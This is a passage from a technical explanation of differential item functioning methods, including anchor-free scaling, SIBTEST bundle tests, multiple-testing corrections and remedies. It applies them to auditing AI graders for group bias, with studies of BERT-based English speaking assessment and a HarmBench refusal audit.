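Another assumption is that most items have no DIF. Chen and colleagues choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the DIF terms. In the five-item example, the true version has the smallest sum, 1.40. When all the slopes are equal, this method sets the zero point at the median of the items' shifts. In the example, the shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the median is 0.

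If a third item also had a shift of 0.5, the median would be 0.5 and the method would fail. With equal slopes, the method is safe if more than half the items have no DIF. If the largest slope is twice the smallest, the guarantee requires two-thirds of the items to have no DIF. The method can work with fewer DIF-free items when the biases run in both directions and roughly balance. In one of the simulations by Chen and colleagues, 14 of the 25 items had DIF, eight favouring one group and six the other, and the method still worked.

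The method calculates p-values without known anchors. It first fits the model with an arbitrary item as the anchor, then moves the whole scale to the best position, and repeats that second step on thousands of randomly perturbed estimates to measure the uncertainty. In a simulation with 250 people per group and five biased items out of 25, the method rated a randomly chosen biased item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unbiased one 94% of the time. A likelihood-ratio test did so 87% of the time when given one true anchor, and 92% of the time when given five or ten. The simulations met the method's assumption that most items are unbiased, so they show how efficiently it uses the data when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

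The lasso, an older method based on the same idea, adds a penalty to the fit for every unit of DIF. The penalty pushes small shifts to exactly zero, and the items at zero serve as anchors. The lasso scored 79% in the same simulation. Its results depend on the size of the penalty, and there is no agreed way to choose that size.

Chen and colleagues also analysed the answers of 823 women and 609 men in the United Kingdom to a personality questionnaire. Their method flagged 4 of the 32 psychoticism items, 10 of the 24 neuroticism items and 11 of the 23 extraversion items. For example, women were more likely than men at the same level of extraversion to say that they had many friends. Nearly half of the extraversion items were flagged, which makes the assumption that most items are sound doubtful, but the result is easier to trust because these items showed DIF in both directions.

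An audit that covers many groups can use a weaker version of the assumption. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* argues that an international test may have no item that is free of DIF in every country. It assumes that only a few combinations of item and country show DIF, so most items must be free of DIF within each country, but those items can differ between countries.

#### Robust scaling

Halpin treats biased items as outliers. He fits the model to each group separately and lets every item give its own estimate of the distance between the groups' scales:

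Y = (d_focal − d_reference) ÷ a_focal

Without DIF, all the items estimate the same number, apart from sampling error. The method then averages these estimates, giving an item less weight the further it lies from the centre and none beyond a cut-off. Halpin sets each item's cut-off so that an item without DIF crosses it 5% of the time. Dropping an item from the average therefore also flags it for DIF. In the five-item example, the plain average of the shifts is 0.28, but with enough data the robust average drops items 4 and 5 and stays at 0.

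Robust scaling also depends on most items being unbiased. In a simulated test of 16 items with 500 people in each group, Halpin gradually increased the number of items that were harder for one group, all by the same amount. Robust scaling kept false alarms acceptably low until 7 of the 16 items were biased. Mantel-Haenszel, the likelihood-ratio test and a version of the lasso got steadily worse as the number of biased items increased.

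Halpin argues that, without outside information, no method can tolerate bias in more than half of the items. If 8 of 16 items favour the reference group by the same amount, it is equally accurate to say that the other 8 favour the focal group. Beyond half, the biased items are treated as the norm. This matters for an AI grader whose bias follows a task category. If the grader marks the focal group down by 0.5 on 15 written explanations but not on 25 computation questions, robust scaling should find the 15 explanations. If there are instead 25 explanations and 15 computation questions, robust scaling will make the computation questions appear to favour the focal group and will underestimate the group's ability by 0.5.

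Robust scaling protects against biased anchors but loses some power. When only one item in a test of ten had DIF, the likelihood-ratio test generally found it more often than robust scaling did. Halpin advises against using robust scaling to test slopes with fewer than 350 people per group.

The choice of method can change which items are flagged for DIF. Halpin compared caregivers' answers to ten questions about the learning of four-year-olds in Fiji and Vietnam, such as whether the child could count to 10 or recognise five letters. The likelihood-ratio test, after purification, found DIF in all ten items. Robust scaling found none in three of them. It found intercept DIF in six items, more than half, but three favoured Fiji and three favoured Vietnam, so the method had not obviously failed.

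In *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (2024), Halpin uses the same idea to measure how much DIF distorts the overall comparison between groups. He estimates the gap in ability twice, once from all items and once with less weight on the biased items. In the five-item example, the two estimates would be 0.28 and 0. An auditor can act on that difference without deciding what to do about each item. But if every item has the same bias, the two estimates agree and are both wrong.

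#### Approximate invariance

The auditor can also assume that every item works slightly differently for the two groups. The auditor then gives the DIF terms a prior distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero with a small spread, and combines it with the data. The result can depend heavily on the chosen spread. A related method called alignment, which psychometricians developed mainly for comparing many groups, chooses the scale that gives the simplest pattern of differences. Another way to do without anchors is to require the shifts to add up to zero, as in the last row of the table. This would be right if the biases cancelled out over the whole test. In the example they do not, and all five items appear to have some DIF.

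#### Pairs of items

Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, avoid the problem by comparing pairs of items. The answers determine how much harder one item is than another, but not how difficult a single item is. In every row of the table, the difference between item 5 and item 1 is 0.8. This shows that the two items do not behave alike across the groups, but not which of them causes the difference. With 40 items there are 780 pairs, so the results are hard to turn into a list of items to review. Yuan, Liu and Han (2021) developed a test that instead compares each item with a single reference point, although Halpin objects that choosing the reference point is still largely a matter of judgement.

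An auditor may find it useful to ask only how task categories compare with each other. Suppose explanation items are on average 0.5 harder for the focal group, relative to computation items, than for the reference group. This holds on any scale, but it doesn't show whether the grader is too harsh on the group's explanations or too generous with its computation. To find out, the auditor needs another source of evidence, such as an expert who re-marks some of the answers.

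### Combinations of groups and groups that nobody recorded

The model can include several characteristics at once. An item may show little DIF by gender or by language and still work badly for multilingual girls. Suppose that, among equally able students, being a girl lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 and being multilingual lowers them by 0.2. If the two effects added up, multilingual girls would be 0.3 behind monolingual boys. If they are 0.6 behind, the other 0.3 comes from the combination. Such groups are often small, so one approach pulls the estimate for each small group towards what the separate effects predict, since those are estimated from more data. When the auditor does not know where to look, tree methods can search the recorded characteristics for the split between students where the items behave most differently. The tests then have to allow for the number of splits tried.

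Many operators of AI graders have no demographic data, and the people a grader treats differently may not form a recorded group. A mixture model assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few hidden classes and estimates from the answers alone how large the classes are, how their abilities differ and which items work differently for them. A class might be students whose long sentences earn them extra credit. An established use is detecting leaked exam questions, where the hidden class is the candidates who saw the questions beforehand and the items with DIF are the leaked ones.

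The scale is harder to fix when the classes are unknown, because identifying the classes and identifying the items with DIF each depend on the other. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023), by Wallin, Chen and Moustaki, estimates both together and uses a lasso penalty to keep most of the DIF terms at zero. The method therefore needs the same kind of assumption about DIF-free items as the methods for known groups.

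Finding two classes is not evidence of DIF on its own, because two classes that share every item curve and differ only in ability are mathematically the same as a single class whose abilities do not follow a bell curve. Wallin and Huang suggest comparing three models: one with a single class, one whose classes differ only in ability, and one whose classes also have different item curves. They also advise running the estimation from many starting points, because the result can depend on where it starts.

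The model also does not show who the members of a class are. Research on the method has found that hidden classes may match a recorded characteristic, such as gender, only weakly. An auditor checking whether a grader disadvantages women would still need to know which students are women. But a grader that responds to writing style will treat people with the same style alike whatever their gender, and hidden classes may describe that behaviour better than a comparison of women and men.

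### Comparison with Mantel-Haenszel

Mantel-Haenszel needs only counts of successes in matched groups. An item response model estimates a slope and an intercept for every item, plus the ability distributions, so it generally needs more data and a reasonable number of items. It is of little use with only one or two essays per student. But it can compare people who answered different questions, as long as enough questions overlap, and it tests slopes directly.

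The extra modelling does not guarantee better results. In Halpin's simulation with several items biased in the same direction, Mantel-Haenszel had fewer false alarms and found more of the biased items than the likelihood-ratio test, even though the data came from a two-parameter model.

A curve of the wrong shape can also create DIF where there is none. On a multiple-choice question, for example, people who do not know the answer may still have a 25% chance of guessing it. If the true chance of success for both groups is 25% plus 75% of an ordinary S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, the log-odds of success rise by 0.59 per unit of ability between abilities of −2 and 0, and by 0.91 between 0 and 2. The two-parameter model allows each curve only one slope. If most of the focal group is in the lower range and most of the reference group in the upper one, the model will fit a flatter curve to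 the focal group, and the item will seem to have non-uniform DIF. Wallin and Huang report that allowing for lopsided curves removed some of the apparent DIF between countries in an international test of maths and science.

Mantel-Haenszel does not assume any particular curve, but in Bolt and Liao's simulations it also gave misleading results when lopsided curves were combined with large differences in ability. With either method, the risk is greatest when the groups differ widely in ability.

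The number of questions an auditor flags can depend heavily on how they run the DIF analysis. *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function ceiling items* ran 272 DIF analyses of the same 35 questions about physical abilities, such as whether people could lift a 50-pound bag of sand. The analyses flagged anywhere from none to all 35 questions. Most flagged few, and every analysis that flagged more than ten used a criterion based on the likelihood ratio.

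Wallin and Huang recommend repeating an analysis with different anchors and assumptions and reporting how far the conclusions change. This can reveal findings that depend on one arbitrary choice, but not a grader that marks a group down everywhere, because every version of the analysis bases its scale on that grader's marks.

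## Testing a whole category and judging a flag

An AI grader may be slightly harsher on one group in every item of a single category. Suppose a test has 40 one-point items: 20 multiple-choice questions, ten computations and ten written explanations. On each explanation, focal students are 3 percentage points less likely to succeed than equally able reference students, for instance 47% instead of 50%. That gap is only 0.28 on the ETS scale, where class B starts at 1, so an auditor who tests the items one at a time will put all ten in class A. Together, the ten gaps lower the average focal student's score by 0.3 points.

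Losses like this matter most near a pass mark. If a student has a 70% chance on each of the ten explanations and needs seven of them to pass, the chance of passing is 65%. With a 67% chance on each, it is 57%.

### Effects that add up or cancel

Chance variation hides such small gaps. With 500 students in each group, the gap on one item has a standard error of about 0.032, which is larger than the gap itself, so a test at the 5% level will detect it only 16% of the time. The auditor should expect to flag one or two of the ten biased items and, by chance, one or two of the thirty sound ones, which is too few to show that the bias is in the explanations.

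Adding up each student's ten explanation scores before comparing the groups works much better. The gap grows tenfold, to 0.3. If scores on the ten items are uncorrelated among equally able students, the standard error grows only by a factor of the square root of ten, to 0.10, and the test detects the gap 85% of the time. A student's explanations probably resemble one another, which reduces the benefit. With a correlation of 0.1, the test detects the gap 59% of the time.

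Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, give the example of maths word problems that depend too much on advanced written English. Each problem may be only slightly biased against students who speak English as a second language, but the test as a whole may still be heavily biased against them.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel. Wallin and Huang write the effect of DIF on a total score, for people of ability θ, as the sum of the effects on the items. With a weight w for each item j, it is

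D(θ) = Σ w_j × [P(Y_j = 1 | θ, focal group) − P(Y_j = 1 | θ, reference group)]

Suppose the grader is also too generous to focal students by 0.03 on each of the ten computations. With equal weights, D is −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, and an audit of total scores won't detect the bias. Each category needs its own test because the biases cancel only for some uses of the scores. If each explanation counts double, D is −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3. The biases also don't cancel when someone uses the category scores separately, for example to choose students for extra help with writing.

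### SIBTEST and differential bundle functioning

The best-known test for a whole bundle is SIBTEST, the Simultaneous Item Bias Test. Its standard reference is Shealy and Stout (1993), *A Model-Based Standardization Approach*. SIBTEST modifies standardization, which averages the gaps in success rates over strata. Psychometricians use the term "differential bundle functioning" when groups perform differently on a bundle after matching.

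The auditor first groups the suspect items into a bundle and the items that the auditor trusts to measure only the construct into a matching subtest. In the example, the bundle is the ten explanations, and the matching subtest is the 20 multiple-choice questions, which are marked with a fixed answer key. The auditor leaves out the computations because the AI grader marked those too.

For every score k on the matching subtest, the auditor then calculates each group's average score on the bundle, Ȳ_Rk for the reference group and Ȳ_Fk for the focal group. The estimated bias is the average gap, weighted by the proportion p_k of focal students with that matching score:

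β = Σ p_k × (Ȳ_Rk − Ȳ_Fk)

A positive β means the bundle favours the reference group. A bundle's β is a gap in points and equals the sum of its items' separate β values. For a single one-point item, β is a gap in the chance of success.

The last step is to divide β by its standard error:

B = β ÷ √(Σ p_k² × (s²_Rk / n_Rk + s²_Fk / n_Fk))

Here n is the number of students in the group with that matching score, and s² is the variance of their bundle scores. If there is no bias, B approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level. With β = 0.30 and a standard error of 0.10, B is 3.0. Shealy and Stout's original test was one-sided, for bias against the focal group. An auditor who does not know the direction in advance needs the two-sided version.

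#### The regression correction

These formulas are correct without adjustment only if both groups have the same distribution of ability. A score on 20 questions is partly luck, so a student who scores 12 is more likely to have been lucky if they come from a weaker group, and unlucky if they come from a stronger one. If the reference group is stronger overall, its students will therefore be somewhat more able than students in the other group with the same matching score, and they will do better even on a fair bundle.

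SIBTEST corrects for this by estimating the true score behind each matching score, separately for each group:

V(k) = M + r × (k − M)

M is the group's average on the matching subtest and r is the subtest's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. Suppose the reference group averages 13, the focal group averages 10 and the reliability is 0.8 in both. For a matching score of 12, the estimated true score is 13 − 0.8 = 12.2 in the reference group and 10 + 1.6 = 11.6 in the focal group.

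The procedure then adjusts both groups' bundle averages to what they would be at the midpoint true score, 11.9. If bundle scores rise by 0.4 points for each point of true score, the procedure lowers the reference average by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and raises the focal average by the same amount. Averages of 6.00 and 5.46 become 5.88 and 5.58, and the gap shrinks from 0.54 to 0.30.

Without the correction, a fair grader would show a gap of 0.24 in this example, almost as large as the real bias. The error grows as the matching subtest gets shorter and less reliable. In the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, including the studied item in the matching score serves the same purpose, but including ten suspect items would be risky because their bias would distort the matching.

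In Shealy and Stout's simulations, SIBTEST with the correction performed about as well as Mantel-Haenszel in many cases with one biased item, and it also performed well with several biased items.

#### What the method needs

The correction cannot fix a biased matching subtest. Shealy and Stout rely on expert opinion, or on evidence at least partly from outside the test, to choose trustworthy items. This is the anchor problem again, and an auditor who has only one AI grader's marks still has no good way to solve it.

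Non-uniform DIF can cancel out in a bundle just as it can in a single item. A variant called crossing SIBTEST estimates the score at which the gap changes sign, then reverses the sign of the gaps on one side of that score so that they add up instead of canceling.

Poly-SIBTEST is a version for graders that award several points per answer. *Examination of Gender-Related Differential Item Functioning Through Poly-BW Indices* describes it as a theory-driven method that assumes no particular shape for the response curves. Researchers have also used it on questionnaires. *Validation of a mobility item bank for older patients in primary care* treated four areas of mobility as four bundles and compared men with women. Crossing SIBTEST accepted only two possible results per item, so the researchers had to reduce the rating scale to "no difficulty" and everything else.

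The usual limits for the size of β apply to single items. Cichrová and colleagues give 0.059 for moderate DIF and 0.088 for large DIF, and more recent work uses slightly higher values. An auditor who divides the example's β by ten gets 0.03 per item, which again looks negligible, as in the item-by-item audit. For a bundle, it is better to report the gap in points and its effect on pass rates or shortlists.

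### Choosing the bundle before seeing the results

Suppose all 40 items are sound, and an auditor runs an item-by-item analysis, picks the ten items that look worst for the focal group and tests them as a bundle. Chance alone will give those ten items an average gap of about 0.04, so β will be about 0.4, four standard errors from zero. This is a stronger result than the truly biased explanations would give, but it reflects only chance and the way the auditor picked the items.

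The auditor therefore has to define the bundle from something other than the results under test. Task categories are convenient because the developer named them before anyone looked for bias. But the same items can often be sorted in several ways, such as by format, topic or difficulty, and trying each one until a result is significant means choosing the bundle from the results again. An auditor with no theory about where the bias lies can use half the students to choose the bundle and the other half to test it.

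The items should also share a second ability or feature, such as the amount of writing. Otherwise, effects within the category may cancel out. If "word problems" includes some about sports and some about relationships, the sports problems may favour boys and the relationship problems girls, leaving the category's β close to zero.

### Many tests and overlapping groups

*Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias* reports 5,546 DIF tests on a postgraduate medical exam, one by sex and one by ethnicity for each of 2,773 questions. At the 5% level, about 277 would be significant by chance even if no question had any DIF.

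The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 items, each test must reach the 0.125% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5% or less, but it also cuts the chance of detecting any given explanation item in the example from 16% to about 1%. If the auditor instead tests four bundles, one of which contains the explanations, the level is 1.25% and the chance of detecting the biased bundle is 69%. Bundling helps because it combines small effects and reduces the number of tests.

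But group membership overlaps, and An and Kim (2025) show in *Beg to DIFfer* that this distorts the calculation in two ways. They simulated 1,000 people taking a 20-item test, with two levels of income and three categories of race. Even this design allows 19 comparisons between groups or combinations of groups. They ran three on one item: Black against white, low income against high income, and Black low-income against white high-income.

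When the item had no DIF, the three tests tended to give false alarms together because they reused many of the same people. This made at least one false alarm less likely than with three independent tests, so the Bonferroni correction was too strict. The problem grew as more of the high-income people were white.

The other problem appears when there is real DIF. An and Kim simulated an item that was easier for high-income people and gave race no effect of its own. The comparison by race still flagged the item too often when race and income overlapped heavily, which An and Kim call "signal interference". As an invented example, suppose low income reduces the chance of success by ten points among equally able people, and 80% of Black and 30% of white test-takers have low incomes. The race comparison will show a gap of 8 − 3 = 5 points, though race has no effect among people with the same income.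 When most of the high-income people in the simulation were Black, the item instead seemed to favour Black test-takers.

The proposed solution is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates how the tests behave for the actual mix of people. The auditor fits a model without DIF to the data, uses it to generate new answers to the item for the same people, and runs all the tests again. Many repetitions show how small the smallest p-value tends to be when there is no DIF, and the auditor can compare the real p-values with that. In the simulations, this kept the false alarm rate at about 5% however much the groups overlapped.

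To deal with signal interference, the auditor puts the estimated income effect into the simulated answers and checks whether the difference by race is larger than income alone would produce. This also worked in the simulations, but the auditor must choose which characteristic to treat as the real source. If income and race both matter, the estimate for the one chosen first will include part of the other's effect, and the second test will miss some real DIF. Choosing the characteristic with the more significant result makes this worse, because a significant estimate tends to be too large. An and Kim recommend writing an analysis plan in advance. They add that the overlap affects ordinary audits by race and income as well as those that test combinations.

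### An audit whose test-takers were AI models

Psychometricians can use the same methods when the test-takers are AI systems. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HarmBench, a benchmark of prompts that try to get AI models to do something harmful. They used published results for 81 models on 398 prompts and counted a response as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect safety score. The reference and focal groups were 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

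The researchers sorted the models into three bands of overall refusal ability and ran the Mantel-Haenszel test on each prompt. To account for running 398 tests, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged a prompt only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums.

When the researchers matched the two companies' models on a single overall score, they flagged 13 prompts on which the models differed, or 17 in a check with logistic regression. HarmBench contains three types of prompt: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers matched the models on a separate ability for each type, only one prompt remained flagged, or two in the check. Sorting the prompts into seven kinds of harm left two flagged, or five in the check.

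An invented example shows how a single score can cause such flags. Suppose company X's models refuse 90% of the copyright prompts and 60% of the rest, while company Y's refuse 60% and 70%. Both average about 269 refusals out of 398, so an auditor who matches on the total will treat the models as equally able. X's models will then seem to have an unfair advantage on the copyright prompts and a disadvantage on the others. There is good evidence that HarmBench mixes several abilities. A statistical model with a separate ability for each of the three prompt types predicted withheld results clearly better than any model with a single ability, and the copyright ability had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Whether an AI system can reproduce a text depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request.

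But matching within a category can hide real bias. If the AI judges had been too lenient towards X's answers to every copyright prompt, the scores for copyright ability would include that leniency and the flags would disappear in the same way. Stewart and colleagues warn that their separate scores, which come from the same prompts they were testing, may absorb real differences between the developers. Likewise, an auditor who matched students on their total for the ten explanations in the example would find nothing wrong.

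The groups were also very small, and models from one company share much of their training, so they are not independent test-takers. These problems may have inflated the original 13 flags. The comparison between closed and open-weight models is easier to interpret. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507, but no prompt was flagged under any of the scores, so in the terms of DIF analysis the large gap looks like impact.

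### What a flag means

A flag shows only a difference between matched people. If the second ability behind that difference is a legitimate part of the construct, it can be reasonable to keep the item, according to Cichrová and colleagues. Otherwise the item should be removed.

Reviewers normally start by checking whether the item needs any knowledge or skill beyond what it is meant to measure, whether the groups are likely to differ in that knowledge or skill, and whether the wording or translation is at fault. Interviews in which people explain how they reached their answers can reveal misunderstandings that reviewers would not think of. On computer-based tests, response times and recorded actions may help too, though Wallin and Huang caution that a quick answer can mean fluency, guessing or lack of interest.

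Reviewers are good at inventing explanations after the fact. An auditor can check for this by mixing unflagged items into the set without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers find as many supposed causes in the unflagged items, their explanations of the flagged ones deserve little weight.

#### Words that go with DIF

Reviews may also fail because there is often no fault to find. Maeda and Lu's *Finding Words Associated with DIF* uses language models to predict DIF from an item's wording and estimates how much each word contributes to the predictions. The data covered 42,180 English and maths items from American state tests and eight pairs of groups. The models explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and white students, a comparison with much less data.

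The words associated with an advantage for girls included "narrator", "summarize", "feelings" and "evidence". For boys, they included "growth", "decay", "rounded" and "nearest". Maeda and Lu concluded that most of the words reflect subtopics the test is supposed to cover. In their view, girls may write better than boys with the same total score, and writing is a skill the English test is meant to measure.

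They also suggest why the flags would fall on the writing items. Suppose a test has 10 writing items and 30 others, and girls do 0.06 better on each writing item than boys with the same total. For the totals to be equal, boys must do 0.02 better on each of the others. With a limit of 0.05, the auditor flags all ten writing items and none of the rest, even though each gap implies the other when the totals are equal.

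This reading of a list of words is plausible but limited. The method finds correlations, so if the phrase "read the following story" is associated with DIF because of the story itself, deleting those four words will not help. Some of the words, such as "a" and "two", look like noise. The names "John" and "Aaron" were associated with an advantage for white students over Black students, which is hard to justify as part of the syllabus. All the items had been written under fairness guidelines that aimed to keep out irrelevant barriers, so the proportion of harmless DIF may be lower in tasks that a company wrote quickly for its own recruitment. A topic's place in the test plan shows only that somebody intended to measure it, so an auditor can still object to a plan that, for example, gives credit for military command in a "leadership" score.

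#### What could be changed

Suk and Lyu try to replace guesswork about causes with a causal analysis. Nobody can change a student's gender to see whether the result changes, so they break group membership into components that somebody could change. For the algebra question about bicycles and tricycles, one component is knowledge of the English prefixes "bi" and "tri", which a short lesson before the test could provide. Another is how well students follow maths lessons in English, which a school could change by teaching in the students' first language. Knowing the prefixes should not affect an algebra score, but following the lessons affects algebra ability itself, so its effect is impact.

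An item is unfair, in Suk and Lyu's definition, if changing the irrelevant component would change the chance of success for people of the same ability:

P(Y would be 1 with the component at level a | θ) ≠ P(Y would be 1 with the component at level a′ | θ)

Suk and Lyu tried this on a 12-question maths test taken by 2,200 American adults. One question gave taxi fares per "quarter mile", and another the price of books by the "dozen". They divided people by whether they had scored at least half marks on a vocabulary test, estimated maths ability from the other ten questions, and adjusted for income and college education. Vocabulary had a significant effect on answers to both questions (p = 0.003 and p = 0.012), and they concluded that both need rewriting.

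Standard Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression tests flagged the same two questions, so the causal analysis changed only their interpretation. That interpretation depends on strong assumptions. One is that no other difference between the groups affects the answers, but people with large vocabularies may also read more carefully or have had better schooling than their college-degree status indicates. Another is that group and component match exactly, which was true here only because the researchers defined the groups by vocabulary score. The study also didn't change anyone's vocabulary to see whether their answers changed. A more convincing test would give randomly chosen people a version with "0.25 miles" and "12 books" and check whether the gap closes.

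The method also needs many people. In simulations with a gap of 0.5 in log-odds between equally able groups, it found the effect 47% of the time with 1,000 people and 97% with 4,000. When the groups differed in ability, a version of the method that allows for this difference found the effect 13% of the time with 1,000 people and 78% with 4,000.

### Rewrite, drop, reweight or keep

Each remedy for a flagged category involves a trade-off. The table shows the main remedies applied to the ten explanations, assuming the 40-item test has a reliability of 0.90 and all items contribute equally to it.

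| Choice | Focal group's loss | Cost to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the items | Unknown until a new trial | The new items may differ in difficulty or in what they measure |
| Drop the items | None | The test no longer covers explanation, and reliability falls to 0.87 |
| Halve their weight | 0.15 points | Explanation counts for less than the test plan intended |
| Keep and justify | 0.3 points | None if the difference belongs to the construct; otherwise the bias stays |

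Rewriting an item is the best choice when the cause is known and easy to remove, as with "dozen". It preserves the content, but the new items need testing, and detecting a small effect like 0.03 per item will again require a bundle and a large sample.

Dropping items is quick, but it does the most damage when the items form a whole category. Without its explanation items, a physics test meant to measure understanding may measure only recall. The loss of reliability matters less, since 0.87 is still high. Dropping only the worst-looking items is no better, because in a bundle of small effects those items look worst mostly by chance.

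Reweighting keeps all the questions, but it reduces legitimate differences in explaining along with the bias. It also harms people in both groups who are unusually good at explaining and helps those who are unusually bad at it. The weights should come from what the job or course requires, and an auditor should be suspicious of a weight whose only justification is that it closes the gap.

The auditor can also keep an item but estimate separate curves for the two groups, so that the item helps to rank people within each group without distorting the comparison between them. Wallin and Huang point out that this changes what the item contributes to comparisons between groups. The practical drawback is that two people with identical answers can receive different scores. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* proposes keeping the items and using a record of what people did during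 the task to estimate the unwanted ability, then adjusting the scoring to reduce its influence. In the email-sorting survey task, the record of clicks and drags might show who struggled with the program. This method requires a detailed log, which an essay or a CV does not provide, and its accuracy depends on how well the unwanted ability is estimated.

Keeping the category unchanged is right if explaining is part of what the test is meant to measure and the groups really differ in that skill. The developer then needs evidence beyond the word "explanation" in the test plan, such as a link between explanation scores and later performance in the course or job. That link should be about equally strong in both groups.

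All these remedies are meant for faulty items, but with an AI grader the items may be fine. If experts mark a sample of the explanations without knowing the students' groups, and their marks show no gap between equally able students from different groups, the problem is in the grader. The developer can then correct the grader or have people mark that category, instead of dropping or reweighting good questions.

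## Auditing AI graders

The mark on a written explanation depends on the question, on what the student wrote and on how the grader responds to it. A DIF analysis compares the marks of equally able students, so the gap it finds can come from any of these. When the grader is the suspect, the auditor has to compare answers of equal quality instead. If S is the mark and q is the quality of the answer, a grader shows differential rater functioning (DRF) when, at some value of q,

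E[S | q, focal group] ≠ E[S | q, reference group]

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose focal students' explanations are 0.1 points worse than those of equally able reference students because the question contains an unfamiliar word, and the AI grader takes another 0.2 points off their scores for style. A DIF analysis would show a gap of 0.3 points, but rewriting the question would close only a third of it. If the focal students' explanations were instead 0.2 points better, the same deduction would cancel their advantage and the DIF analysis would show no gap.

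AI graders also allow experiments that are hard to run on human markers, who would remember an essay they had already marked. An auditor can have an AI grader mark the same essay ten times, or mark two versions that differ only in spelling, using separate sessions so that no mark influences the next. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* that this lets auditors isolate the effect of a single feature of the writing.

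### What each matching variable hides

Auditors can't observe the quality of an answer directly, so they need a proxy for it. The easiest to obtain is the grader's own total score, but that proxy fails when the bias affects every mark, because the total is then biased too.

A grader can't influence scores on a separate test, such as multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key. But such a test measures the student rather than the quality of the answer being graded. If one group explains better than its multiple-choice results suggest, that real difference will look like leniency by the grader.

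Human marks on the same answers come closest to what the auditor wants, but they may also be biased. If the human markers and the AI grader both take half a point off the focal group's explanations, their marks agree and the audit misses the bias. If only the human markers do, a fair AI grader will seem to favour the focal group by half a point.

The other weakness is random error, the problem that SIBTEST's regression correction addresses. Among answers with the same human mark, those from the stronger group are slightly better on average. If the groups' average quality differs by D points and the human marks have a reliability of r within each group, the remaining difference in quality is

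(1 − r) × D

With r = 0.7 and D = 1, a perfect AI grader would appear to be 0.3 points harsher on the weaker group. Averaging two independent human marks raises the reliability to 0.82 and reduces the false gap to 0.18 points. Three marks reduce it to about 0.13. This effect may explain part of the under-scoring of weak writers in the Hamburg physics study, since weaker writers also tended to be weaker at physics and the matching variable was an expert's rating.

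| Matched on | Bias that stays hidden | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's own total | Bias in all of its marks | Fair categories look tilted because others are biased |
| A separate test | Bias that offsets a real difference in skill | A real difference in skill looks like grader bias |
| Human marks on the same answers | Bias that the human markers share | Random error makes a fair grader look harsh on the weaker group |

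### Early tests on spoken English

The first studies to apply DIF methods to graders built on modern language models used the speaking section of ELPA21, an English test for schoolchildren that education agencies in seven American states share. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022) studied one question for second- and third-graders, and the median answer lasted under five seconds. The study used Google's speech recognition to turn 9,505 recordings into text, then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the human marks of 0, 1 or 2.

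The researchers ran 14 Wald tests comparing girls with boys and six home-language groups with Spanish speakers. None was significant after correction for multiple testing. The closest was a difference in difficulty for Vietnamese speakers, with a p-value of 0.0025 against a threshold of 0.0018. The human marks showed no significant differential item functioning (DIF) either. The analysis left out 642 recordings for which the software returned no text, sometimes because a child had whispered. If that happens more often in one group, the grading system treats that group worse, and an analysis of the remaining marks will miss it.

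Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, used three questions of different lengths for each of two age groups, because one very short question gives a grader little to respond to. Of the 15,000 students, 8,377 were in grades 2 to 3 and 6,623 were in grades 9 to 12. The researchers compared nine first-language groups with Spanish speakers, matching students on their results in listening, reading and writing. They left out speaking results so that any bias in those marks would not affect the matching.

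The study sorted the students into ten strata, calculated a standardized mean difference for each group, and divided it by the standard deviation of the marks. It then averaged the absolute values of the nine differences. In grades 9 to 12, the average for the human marks was 0.196 standard deviations, which is moderate under the usual classification (0.17 to 0.25). The average for BERT's marks was 0.025 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.039. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.025 is a quarter of a point.

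An average of absolute values is never negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With groups of the sizes in this study, chance could contribute about 0.05, so it would not explain most of the 0.196. DIF also grew with the length of the answer. In grades 9 to 12, it was 0.184 standard deviations larger on the long-answer question than on the short-answer one, which may be why the 2022 study found so little.

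In grades 9 to 12, human markers gave students from nearly every other language group higher speaking marks than Spanish speakers with the same results in the rest of the test. This does not show that the markers were unfair, because the question could also have produced the gap, or the other students may have spoken better English relative to their reading and writing.

The additional 0.025 is easier to interpret because both sets of marks are for the same answers by the same students. A real difference in speaking skill should affect both sets, so the change must come from switching graders. BERT received only the transcripts and could not hear accents, yet its marks showed no less DIF than those of people who heard the recordings. Kwako and colleagues conclude that removing the sound did not reduce bias, but add that the human markers might still have reacted to accents if students with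 different accents also used different words.

Speech recognition was a plausible source of bias, since Amazon's software got 26.3% of words wrong for Vietnamese speakers in grades 9 to 12, compared with 16.5% for all students. BERT's marks for these students nevertheless stayed close to the human ones. *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023) then tested two ways of training a grader to show less differential item functioning (DIF). Both could reduce DIF but had limitations, especially when its source was unknown. A developer who equalizes the groups' matched marks may be removing a real difference in speaking ability.

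### Marking the same answers twice

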